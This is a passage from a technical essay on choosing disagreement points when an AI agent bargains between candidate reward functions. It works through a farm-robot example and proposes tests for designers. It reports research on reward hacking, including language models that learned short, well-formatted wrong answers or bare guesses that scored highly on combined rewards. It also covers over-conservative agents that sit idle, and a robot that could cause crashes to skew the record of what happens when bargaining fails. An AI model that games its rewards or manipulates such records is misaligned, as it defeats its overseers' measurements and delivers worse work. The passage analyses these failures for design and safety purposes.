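Armstrong distinguishes threats from offers by whether they make the other side worse or better off than the default. This distinction helps only if someone has settled the default beforehand.

### Equilibrium points

Diffractor proposes that each player's fallback be the best reply to the others' fallbacks, judged only by what happens if the talks fail, so that nobody chooses a fallback in order to hurt anyone. The result is a Nash equilibrium or, preferably, a correlated equilibrium, in which the players may also coordinate through a shared random signal. Correlated equilibria are much easier to compute than Nash equilibria, and any mixture of two correlated equilibria is also a correlated equilibrium. In the two-team example, team 1 does better by working than by blocking if the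 talks fail, so the fallback is (4, 4) and the split is 5/5.

Candidate reward functions do not threaten one another, but a designer could create threats by accident. Suppose the designer trains a separate subagent on each candidate and uses their joint behaviour as the disagreement point. If each subagent is rewarded for its candidate's score in the final bargain, training will favour disagreement points that lower the other candidate's score. Rewarding each subagent only for its candidate's score at the disagreement point removes this incentive. This choice is one line in the training set-up, and it determines which row of the table above applies.

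On the farm, however, removing threats is not enough. Suppose one subagent controls the sprayer and the other controls the predators. If the subagent with the sprayer is trained on R1, it will spray everything, simply because that kills the most insects.

| Subagent with the sprayer | Fallback | Bargain |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | (10, −1000) | A |
| R2, predators released | (0, 10) | B |
| R2, predators kept in | (4, 7) | C |

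All three fallbacks are equilibria for their division of control, assuming that the predators don't change how many insects the sprayer kills and that the farm is healthiest with predators and no spraying. In the last two rows, the R2 subagent's best reply is to leave the sprayer off if the predators are released and to spray selectively if they aren't. The R1 subagent controls the predators and would prefer the last row, but it can't raise its score by changing only its own choice, so nothing determines which equilibrium results. Diffractor calls this lack of uniqueness one of the proposal's two big problems. A reader suggests bargaining in rounds over which equilibrium to use as the fallback, hoping that the disagreement shrinks each time, but nobody in the discussion shows that it would.

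Dividing control is a known difficulty in multi-objective optimisation, where researchers already use equilibria as disagreement points. Binois and colleagues describe starting from the Nash equilibrium of a game in which each objective controls some of the design variables. They warn that an arbitrary division can have unknown effects on the solution, and suggest giving each variable to the objective it influences most. An advantage of the equilibrium is that rescaling an objective does not change it, as long as the rescaling preserves the objective's ranking. The square-root distortion therefore does not affect the equilibrium, though it still affects the bargain that follows.

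In its main test, *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* trains a neural network to solve an equation for fluid flow on a line divided into three regions. Each region has its own small expert network and error measure. In the competitive phase, each expert reduces the error in its own region. When the gradients are small enough, the three current errors become the disagreement point, and the whole network then maximises a smoothed Nash product. The method outperformed three established optimisers on this problem. The switch requires only that each expert has almost stopped improving, so the disagreement point may not be a true equilibrium. The candidate reward functions of a farm robot have no natural division like these regions, so a designer would have to invent one.

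The other big problem Diffractor names is extending the idea beyond two players, since what a group can achieve depends on whether the rest cooperate or fight. *Threat Equilibria and Fair Settlements in Cooperative Games* lets every possible group choose a joint threat. When players can pay one another, two conditions determine a unique settlement. It is closely related to the Shapley value, which rewards players according to what they add to each group they might join. Treutlein finds that with an equilibrium as the disagreement point, there may be no agreement that every group is willing to keep. He considers this a strong argument against the equilibrium point. The problem matters less for candidate reward functions, because they cannot leave the agent and act on their own.

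A comment on Diffractor's proposal suggests basing the disagreement point on what really happens when bargaining breaks down. If the parties always agree, nobody observes this, so the comment proposes assuming that talks sometimes fail and using the observed consequences. A robot's designers could measure something similar by recording what the robot does when its bargaining software crashes. But that record would reflect the emergency behaviour the engineers chose, and the robot could influence the record by causing crashes.

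### Splitting decisions

Dividing one decision into several also changes the bargain, even if nobody lies or changes the fallback. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also where to give money. A single bargain over both questions gave (9, 9), while separate bargains gave two coin tosses worth (0, 0).

Each theory has 19 points at stake on one question and only 1 on the other, but bargaining over each question separately leaves this difference out. Someone who controls the agenda could therefore prevent a good compromise just by asking for a separate vote on each question.

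Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this as a serious objection to Nash bargaining. Nobody can decide everything at once, so a usable method should give roughly the same answer for a small part of a problem as for the whole. Averaging does this if the moral issues are separable under every theory.

Resetting the disagreement point for each question is part of the problem. Suppose Jenny keeps (−10, −10) as the fallback for her whole day and, when deciding one question, assumes that a coin toss will settle the other. Letting two die then has gains of 9.5 and 19.5, while killing one has gains of 10.5 and 0.5. The Nash product is much higher for letting two die. It is also higher for reducing extinction risk, so two separate bargains now reach (9, 9). This works only because Jenny has an estimate of the value of everything else in her day, and a designer would need the same kind of estimate for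 the agent.

### Merging decisions and bargaining in stages

Bargaining once over complete policies avoids the trades lost by splitting, but a designer can still manipulate the result by bundling in a decision that isn't in dispute. Suppose the farm's well needs repair, which would add 1,000 points under R2 and nothing under R1. If the designer bundles the repair with the choice of spraying policy and keeps inaction, at (0, 0), as the disagreement point, R2's gain at C rises from 7 to 1,007. This reduces R2's weight, and the robot chooses A with probability 17%. Without the repair in the bundle, it would choose C with certainty.

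Someone who wants more spraying could therefore add generous improvements in farm health to the package. Everyone accepts this added option, and it leaves the disagreement point unchanged, whereas adding a terrible policy that nobody would choose moves the worst-outcome point.

Bargaining in stages removes the effect. The robot first makes the decisions that lower no candidate's reward, and the result becomes the fallback for decisions on which the candidates disagree. Once the well is repaired, the fallback is (0, 1000), so C again has gains of 4 and 7 and the robot chooses it.

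Bargaining in stages can also correct a bad fallback. When the farm would be lost without constant attention, the inaction point was (0, −800) and the robot gave A a probability of 6.7%. If the robot first bargains over a short list that leaves out A, it picks C. If C then becomes the fallback for a second bargain over all policies, the robot stays with C, because A would lower R2's score. In the second stage, the robot can still adopt any new policy that is better under both candidates.

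However, the designer has to choose the list of first-stage options. Whatever wins the first stage becomes the status quo, so a poor list can entrench a poor policy. For example, if the first stage allowed only B, R2 would have a fallback of 10 and C would be ruled out for good. Stages also prevent potentially useful trades between decisions. Jenny's two questions belong in the same bargain, but the well repair belongs in an earlier one because every candidate accepts it without needing a concession in return.

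### Duplicated candidates

A person who supplies candidates might try to gain influence by submitting the same one several times. This would work if the Nash product had no exponents. In the ten-hour example with linear candidates, listing the second candidate three times would turn the product into x(10 − x)³ and cut the first task from 5 hours to 2.5.

Credence weights prevent this because powers of the same number add up. If three copies share a credence of 1/2, each has an exponent of 1/6, and

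$$(10-x)^{1/6}\,(10-x)^{1/6}\,(10-x)^{1/6} = (10-x)^{1/2}$$

The first task keeps its 5 hours. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence. They contrast it with the rule of following the theory with the highest credence, under which splitting a theory in two can make it lose the lead.

The protection works only if the copies split one credence between them. If software gives every entry on the list the same credence, four entries get 1/4 each and the first task gets 2.5 hours again. Designers therefore have to assign credences to distinct hypotheses about what people want, and check whether a new entry is an old one in slightly different words, which takes judgement for near-copies.

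The copies must also share a disagreement value. Suppose the second candidate appears twice, with a credence of 1/4 each time, but one copy has a claimed fallback of 6 hours instead of 0. The first task again gets only 2.5 hours. Lowering that copy's credence to 0.1% and moving the rest to the other copy doesn't solve the problem. This reduces the copy's weight in the product, but the bargain must still give every candidate at least its disagreement value. The second task therefore gets at least 6 hours, and the first gets just under 4. A designer can prevent this by scoring one stated fallback under every candidate, instead of accepting disagreement values from whoever supplies a candidate.

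## How to test a disagreement point before relying on it

A disagreement point is a short list of numbers, so a designer can test it before an agent acts on it. The farm robot's designer needs only the table of policy values. For a larger agent, the designer can use a pool of sampled policies, but the test may then fail only because the sampling missed a good policy.

### Check that a better policy exists

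The designer starts by looking for a lottery that beats the disagreement point under every candidate. If q<sub>π</sub> is the probability of policy π, this means solving

$$\max_{q,\,t}\; t \quad\text{such that}\quad \sum_\pi q_\pi V_i(\pi) - d_i \ge t \;\text{ for every candidate } i$$

A positive t means that such a lottery exists. Changing the candidates' units can change the size of t but not its sign. On the farm, t is 4.02 with inaction as the disagreement point and 0.71 with the current routine. It is −0.14 with the old health record of 9.5, which left the bargain without a solution.

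When t is zero or negative, the designer can remove one candidate at a time and solve the problem again. If removing a candidate makes t positive, that candidate was preventing agreement. The designer should then check whether that candidate's scores reflect a real harm or only noise.

### Turn the weights into an exchange rate

Dividing each candidate's credence by its gain gives the weights the bargain implies. The ratio of two weights is an exchange rate, which people can judge more easily than a disagreement point. If the disagreement point is each candidate's lowest value, the farm robot's gains are 5 under R1 (insects killed) and 839 under R2 (the health of the farm). At equal credences, the robot would give up 168 points of farm health for one point of dead insects. If the disagreement point is inaction, it would give up only 1.75 points.

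The designer can describe both trades to the operators and ask which they would accept. If the operators can name a rate, the robot may not need to bargain, because averaging the candidates at that rate would be simpler.

### Move the point and the credences

The designer should next vary each entry over the range that the evidence allows, for example by simulating an idle season under many kinds of weather. At equal credences, the robot chooses C (targeted spraying) with certainty whenever both gains at C are positive and

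$$0.75 \le \frac{7-d_2}{4-d_1} \le 168$$

On a graph, these disagreement points fill a wedge with its tip at C. The inaction point, (0, 0), is well inside it. If d<sub>2</sub> stays at 0, d<sub>1</sub> can be anywhere from −5.3 to 3.96 without leaving the wedge. The current routine, at (1, 8), is outside the wedge, where small errors matter more. Each half-point error in its health score changes the probability of C by about 8 percentage points.

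With two candidates, if two disagreement points lead to the same policy, so does every point between them. This can fail with three or more candidates, so the designer should test points in between as well as the ends of the range.

The test should also vary the credences. With inaction as the disagreement point, the robot picks C for any credence in R1 from 30% to about 99%.

### Add and remove policies and candidates

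Four changes are worth trying:

- Add a policy that is worse than an existing one under every candidate. The choice should stay the same.
- Remove the chosen policy, in case it turns out to be impossible. The next choice should still be tolerable.
- Add a very improbable candidate that objects to everything except inaction. The agent should not stop working.
- Split a candidate into two copies that share its credence. The choice should stay the same.

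Removing C is especially informative on the farm because it shows that the worst-outcome and random-dictator disagreement points depend on a good compromise being available. Without C, the probability of A (spraying everything) rises from 17% to 44% with the worst-outcome point and from 33% to 47% with the random-dictator point. With inaction or the routine as the disagreement point, the robot falls back on its routine.

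The designer should also compare the bargain with the plain average and the soft-minimum. Both choose C on the farm, so if the bargain gives A a large chance, that points to a problem with the disagreement point. Agreement among the rules is weaker evidence, because they all use the same candidate values. The average needs a common scale, so the designer should repeat the comparison at every exchange rate that the operators find plausible.

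### Score the result with an outside measure

In the last test, the designer scores the bargain's result with a measure that was not used in the bargain. Suppose this measure is the farm's profit for a season, which is 8 under C, 6 under B (natural predators only), and -50 under A.

| Test | Inaction | Current routine | Worst outcome | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen policy | C | B 54%, C 46% | C 83%, A 17% | C 67%, A 33% |
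| R2 points given up for one R1 point | 1.75 | 0.75 | 168 | 168 |
| Share of possible gain, R1 / R2 | 40% / 70% | 9% / 31% | 50% / 83% | 20% / 33% |
| Chance of A after adding D, which kills no insects and poisons the soil | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Chance of A without C | 0% | 0% | 44% | 47% |
| Chance of idling after adding the objecting candidate at 1% credence | 100% | 0.1% | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| Profit, held out of the bargain | 8 | 6.9 | −1.7 | −11.3 |

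The "share of possible gain" is the candidate's gain in the bargain divided by its gain from its own favourite policy.

An outside measure helps only if its errors differ from the candidates' errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* shows that random noise in a single outside measure looks exactly like an error that all the evaluators share. It proposes using two outside measures with unrelated errors. Language models may not be different enough from one another for this. In the paper's comparison of two held-out models as judges, the models' rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended questions. A fact, such as the harvest or the correct answer to a sum, is a better outside measure where one exists.

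### Signs of over-conservatism and Goodhart effects

A bargain is probably over-conservative if its result stays close to the fallback. The share of possible gain measures this without depending on units. It is only 9% for R1 when the current routine is the disagreement point, and it would be zero for both candidates if the routine were already efficient. But a high share doesn't show that a policy is safe. The worst-outcome point has the highest shares in the table because almost any result is a large gain over a terrible fallback.

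Over-conservatism can also mean that one candidate holds nearly all the weight. Removing candidates one at a time is a more reliable way to check this than looking at the raw weights, which change with the units. In the farm example with the objecting candidate included and inaction as the disagreement point, removing R1 or R2 leaves the robot idle, but removing the objector makes it return to C. Another clue is that the result barely changes when the designer changes the credences a lot.

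One sign of a Goodhart effect is any appreciable probability of a policy that some candidate reward function scores as catastrophic compared with a concrete standard such as inaction. Another is a held-out score that falls as the agent optimises harder. The designer can check for this by saving the policy at several stages of the search and scoring each version.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* offers a shortcut for language models trained with a penalty λ on moving away from the original model. After ideal training on a reward r, the change in a held-out score h is

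$$\operatorname{Cov}_{\text{original}}\!\left(h,\; \frac{e^{r/\lambda}}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{original}}\bigl[e^{r/\lambda}\bigr]}\right)$$

A developer can estimate this from the original model's answers, before any training. Lowering λ means optimising harder. For a bargain, r would be the weighted sum of the candidate reward functions, with weights recalculated for each λ. In tests on summarising and safety, about a thousand answers per prompt were usually enough to estimate the gain in the reward used for training. Small values of λ, where Goodhart effects are most likely, needed more.

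### When two disagreement points seem equally good

Chun and Thomson (1990), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, study parties who know what they could agree on but not what will happen if they fail to agree. The parties can settle now, using the average of the possible disagreement points, or wait until they learn the true one. The main condition is that settling early should leave nobody worse off, on average, than waiting. If F(d) is the settlement from disagreement point d, and α is the probability that d is the true point and not d′, this means that for every party

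$$F\bigl(\alpha d + (1-\alpha)d'\bigr) \ge \alpha F(d) + (1-\alpha)F(d')$$

Together with some standard conditions, this leaves only rules that move from the disagreement point to the frontier in a direction that does not depend on the disagreement point. The egalitarian solution, which gives everyone the same gain, is the best-known example.

When the frontier is straight, the Nash bargain meets the condition. In the ten-hour example with equal credences, suppose the fallback is equally likely to be (4, 0) or (0, 0). Waiting to learn which it is would give the first task either 7 or 5 hours, an average of 6. Settling now from the average fallback, (2, 0), also gives it 6 hours.

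The condition fails in the farm example. Suppose the designer thinks the inaction point, (0, 0), and the worst-outcome point, (0, −1000), are equally reasonable. Running both bargains and tossing a coin between the results gives A a probability of 8%, for expected values of 4.5 under R1 and about −77 under R2. Averaging the points first gives (0, −500), from which the robot picks C with certainty. This lowers the expected value under R1 from 4.5 to 4, so a party that cared only about dead insects would prefer to wait. The egalitarian solution meets the condition here, but it does so by giving A a probability of 50% from the averaged point.

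The failure matters less for a designer than for people, because R1 does not suffer from settling early and the averaged point leads to a much better result for the farm. Averaging also has a practical advantage, because if for each point some lottery beats it under every candidate, then a mixture of those lotteries beats the average. In this example, the robot stays with C until the designer gives the worst-outcome point more than about 66% of the weight.

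However, Chun and Thomson's parties are unsure about a fact they will eventually learn. A designer who doesn't know what the weather would do to an idle farm is in the same position, and can reasonably use the expected value. But a designer who can't decide whether to use inaction or the worst outcome as the disagreement point is unsure which standard to apply, and no future event will settle that. Averaging the two is then just another choice, and the weights need the same tests as any other disagreement point. If both points lead to the same policy, the designer doesn't have to choose between them, though it is still worth checking whether adding new policies would affect them differently.

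### What experiments on combining rewards show

Recent experiments have mostly compared ways of combining rewards without mentioning disagreement points. They show how quickly an agent can exploit a combined reward, even when each part is sensible. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on mathematics problems with equal, fixed weights on accuracy, format and length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%, because the model had learned to give short, neatly formatted wrong answers.

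Training reduced the model's average accuracy on three sets of test problems from 55.9% to 37.5%. When Yuan and colleagues instead raised the weight of any reward that was lagging, unstable or no longer improving, accuracy reached 60.7%. With a simpler rule that gave more weight to low-scoring rewards, it reached 43.5%. A Nash bargain with zero as the disagreement point also favours low scorers, so this result is weak evidence that favouring them may not be enough to prevent reward hacking.

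Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, studied a similar failure with two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer under 200 tokens. Their defence, trust-anchored gating, counts brevity only when the answer is correct. The reward is

$$R_{\text{correct}}\,\frac{1+\lambda R_{\text{brief}}}{1+\lambda}$$

where λ, set to 1 in the experiments, controls the bonus for brevity. Li and colleagues don't present this as bargaining, but the formula is proportional to

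$$(R_{\text{correct}} - 0)\,\bigl(R_{\text{brief}} + 1/\lambda\bigr)$$

This rule is a product of gains with disagreement values of 0 for correctness and −1/λ for brevity. The other rules in the comparison also correspond to choices of disagreement values. The minimum of two yes-or-no rewards equals their product, so both disagreement values are 0. Moving both values equally far below zero turns the product into the sum, apart from a change of scale. Moving only brevity's value far below zero reduces the product to correctness alone.

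| Rule | Disagreement values (correct, brief) | Problems solved within four tries | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0, 0 | 22% | 9 |
| Sum | both far below 0 | 22% | 9 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 0, −1 | 58% | 175 |
| Correctness only | 0, far below 0 | 63% | 310 |

These results are for a four-billion-parameter model. Under the sum and the minimum, it learned to write a bare guess, which was always short and sometimes right. Lowering both disagreement values together made no difference, but lowering only the one for brevity restored most of the accuracy. This fits the Nash bargain, in which a lower disagreement value reduces a candidate's influence.

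The parallel is not exact, because the gate multiplies the rewards for each answer and then averages the products, whereas a Nash bargain averages each reward first and then multiplies the averages. Li and colleagues also knew that correctness was the main goal, but a designer with several candidate reward functions does not know which one should be.

One proposed test is to train the model briefly on each reward alone and trust the reward that moves it least from its ordinary behaviour. Shortcuts such as bare guesses are rare in an untrained model, so a reward that encourages them moves it further. The test picked out correctness in every setting tried, and on the two smaller models the other reward moved the model between 2.8 and 23 times as far. However, a small movement doesn't guarantee that a reward matches what people want. In the farm example, the test might flag R1, since maximising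 it takes the robot furthest from its routine.

Lowering the weight on the less important reward was not a reliable alternative. When Li and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for answering with negative numbers, every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to almost only negative answers.

### How much an ensemble can recover

An ensemble is a group of reward models or judges whose scores the developer combines. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* tested every possible panel drawn from five judges on 320 school mathematics problems. A very small language model wrote up to 32 answers to each problem, and the answer with the highest combined score was selected. On the 120 problems reserved for the final comparison, averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct answer 10.0% of the time, taking the minimum score did so 10.8% of the time, and using the best single judge did so 7.5%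 of the time. None of the differences from the average was statistically clear. Perfect selection would have reached about 37%.

Using five judges instead of one improved results by about 2.8 percentage points. But in a separate test, four judges provided only about as much independent information as one and a half. This setting is hard for any rule because the small model answered correctly only 3% of the time, and stronger models may give different results.

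*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* explains mathematically why larger ensembles give diminishing returns. The part of the error that differs between reward models shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of their number, so halving it takes four times as many models. Weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model exponentially increases the effect of the remaining errors. The paper reports no experiments with ensembles.

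None of this work deliberately varied a disagreement point or tested a Nash bargain, so it can't show whether inaction is safer than current behaviour, or whether either is safer than a random dictator. The comparison by Li and colleagues comes closest, but its link to disagreement values is derived algebraically, and it covers only two simple rewards.

### Evidence on the price of caution

A cautious starting point can also behave badly after further training. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on pairs of better and worse answers, at three strengths of a setting meant to keep it close to its original behaviour. They then trained each version to score highly on a group of three reward models and tracked its accuracy on mathematics problems. Their measure of damage adds up the periods in which the reward models' score ran ahead of accuracy.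 The total was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative.

This evidence is weak because it comes from only three settings and one family of models, and the reward models' score was behind accuracy for most of the training. In the least conservative version, the gap reached about minus three million, probably because the calculation divided by a starting accuracy of zero. Variety was almost identical in all three versions, which counts against the proposed explanation that conservative training makes answers less varied. The proof in the appendix also shows the opposite of the stated proposition. Still, the result is a reason to repeat the tests after any further training, even if the disagreement point passed the first time.

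Earlier work shows more clearly what an agent loses by being cautious. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) asked what an agent should believe when two sources imply different reward functions. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design, simulates mixtures, in different proportions, of the behaviours that score highest under each source, then finds reward functions that would explain each mixture. If the agent follows any of these reward functions, the true reward is at least as high as if it had followed the worse of the two sources.

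One test uses a small simulated kitchen where an agent can turn flour into dough or pasta, and dough into cake or toast. One source strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. If the agent allows for both sources being wrong about their favourites, it should leave the flour alone, because pasta might be best. But dough is useful for both cake and toast, so the agent should make it if it trusts what the sources have in common. No method can do both, so a designer has to decide how much useful work to give up for protection against errors. Even Multitask Inverse Reward Design, which normally makes the dough when one source favours only cake and the other only toast, occasionally did nothing.

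*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines cautious planning with questions to the designer. A simulated robot crosses grids that contain unfamiliar features. For each batch of grids, the designer sees how several reward functions would make the robot behave and picks the best one for each grid. Until the robot has learned enough, it plans using the lowest plausible reward for each square or subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Liampas reports that this method was more efficient and accurate than earlier ones and adapted quickly to new features.

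In the evaluation, Liampas compared the cautious robot with one that maximised the average reward and with one that knew the true reward function. A designer could also make these comparisons in simulation, treating each candidate in turn as the true reward function, to measure how much reward the robot loses by bargaining from a given disagreement point.

### Shared errors and missing candidates

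No disagreement point can correct an error that all candidates share. Suppose each candidate's score for a policy is the policy's true value plus an error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* points out that we could add any amount to the true value and subtract it from every candidate's error without changing any score. We therefore can't tell from the scores which combination of true value and errors is correct. A bargain that uses only those scores will choose the same policy whichever combination is correct, wherever its disagreement point lies.

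Any test that uses only R1 and R2 would miss the error in the values of 5 and 12 that they assign to the untested chemical. The robot chose the chemical with the current routine as the disagreement point, and it makes the same choice with inaction or the lowest values over all policies. With a random dictator, it chooses the chemical half the time and sprays everything the other half. Measuring what the chemical does to a small plot could reveal the error.

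A missing reward function causes the same kind of trouble. If the operators also care about clean drinking water but no candidate measures it, the robot will pollute the water for even a small improvement under both R1 and R2. Using the current routine as the disagreement point doesn't help, because the bargain protects only the routine's scores for insects and farm health, and water quality affects neither score.

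Adding candidates makes it more likely that the right one is on the list. When two sources disagree about several features of the world, Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest considering every combination of the two sources' values for those features. If the sources disagree about ten features, this gives 1,024 candidates. Each would have a veto in a Nash bargain, so adding candidates to avoid missing the right one can easily make the outcome too conservative. And if both sources are wrong about the same feature, none of the combinations will be right.

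### When to ask the designers

If a quick question can settle which candidate reward function is right, asking is better than bargaining. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice, who has said she wants the shortest flight but usually buys cheap ones. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours respectively. One candidate penalizes an hour nine times as much as a dollar, and the other does the reverse.

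With equal credences and the worst-outcome point, the assistant books the $2 flight with probability 87% and the $6 flight with probability 13%. With the random-dictator point, the probability of the $6 flight rises to 34%. Alice could say in one sentence which candidate is right, and the assistant could then book her favourite flight, which is worth −18 under either candidate. The first bargain is worth only about −44 under one candidate and −27 under the other, so the assistant should ask her unless her time is extremely valuable.

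Asking is most useful when reasonable disagreement points lead to different policies, when no policy beats the disagreement point, or when the next action can't be undone. For the last case, Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapt Turner and colleagues' attainable utility preservation. Their agent chooses the action a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_r\bigl[\max\bigl(Q_r(s,\varnothing)-Q_r(s,a),\,0\bigr)\bigr]$$

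Q(s, a) is the expected future reward after action a in state s, Q<sub>r</sub> is the same quantity under a possible reward function r, and ∅ is again the no-op. The penalty counts only losses, and λ sets its strength. Because the penalty applies only when the agent picks its next action, the agent can begin a plan and pause just before an irreversible step. In the kitchen, it could make the dough and then ask whether Alice wants cake or toast.

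The choice of question matters too. Asking the farm's operators whether R1 or R2 is right would often change nothing, since the robot picks C for most credences when inaction is the disagreement point. Asking how much farm health they would give up to kill more insects would help more, as would showing them what each policy does and asking whether the scores leave out anything important. The operators may not know the answer for something new, like the untested chemical, in which case the robot should leave it alone until someone has tested it.
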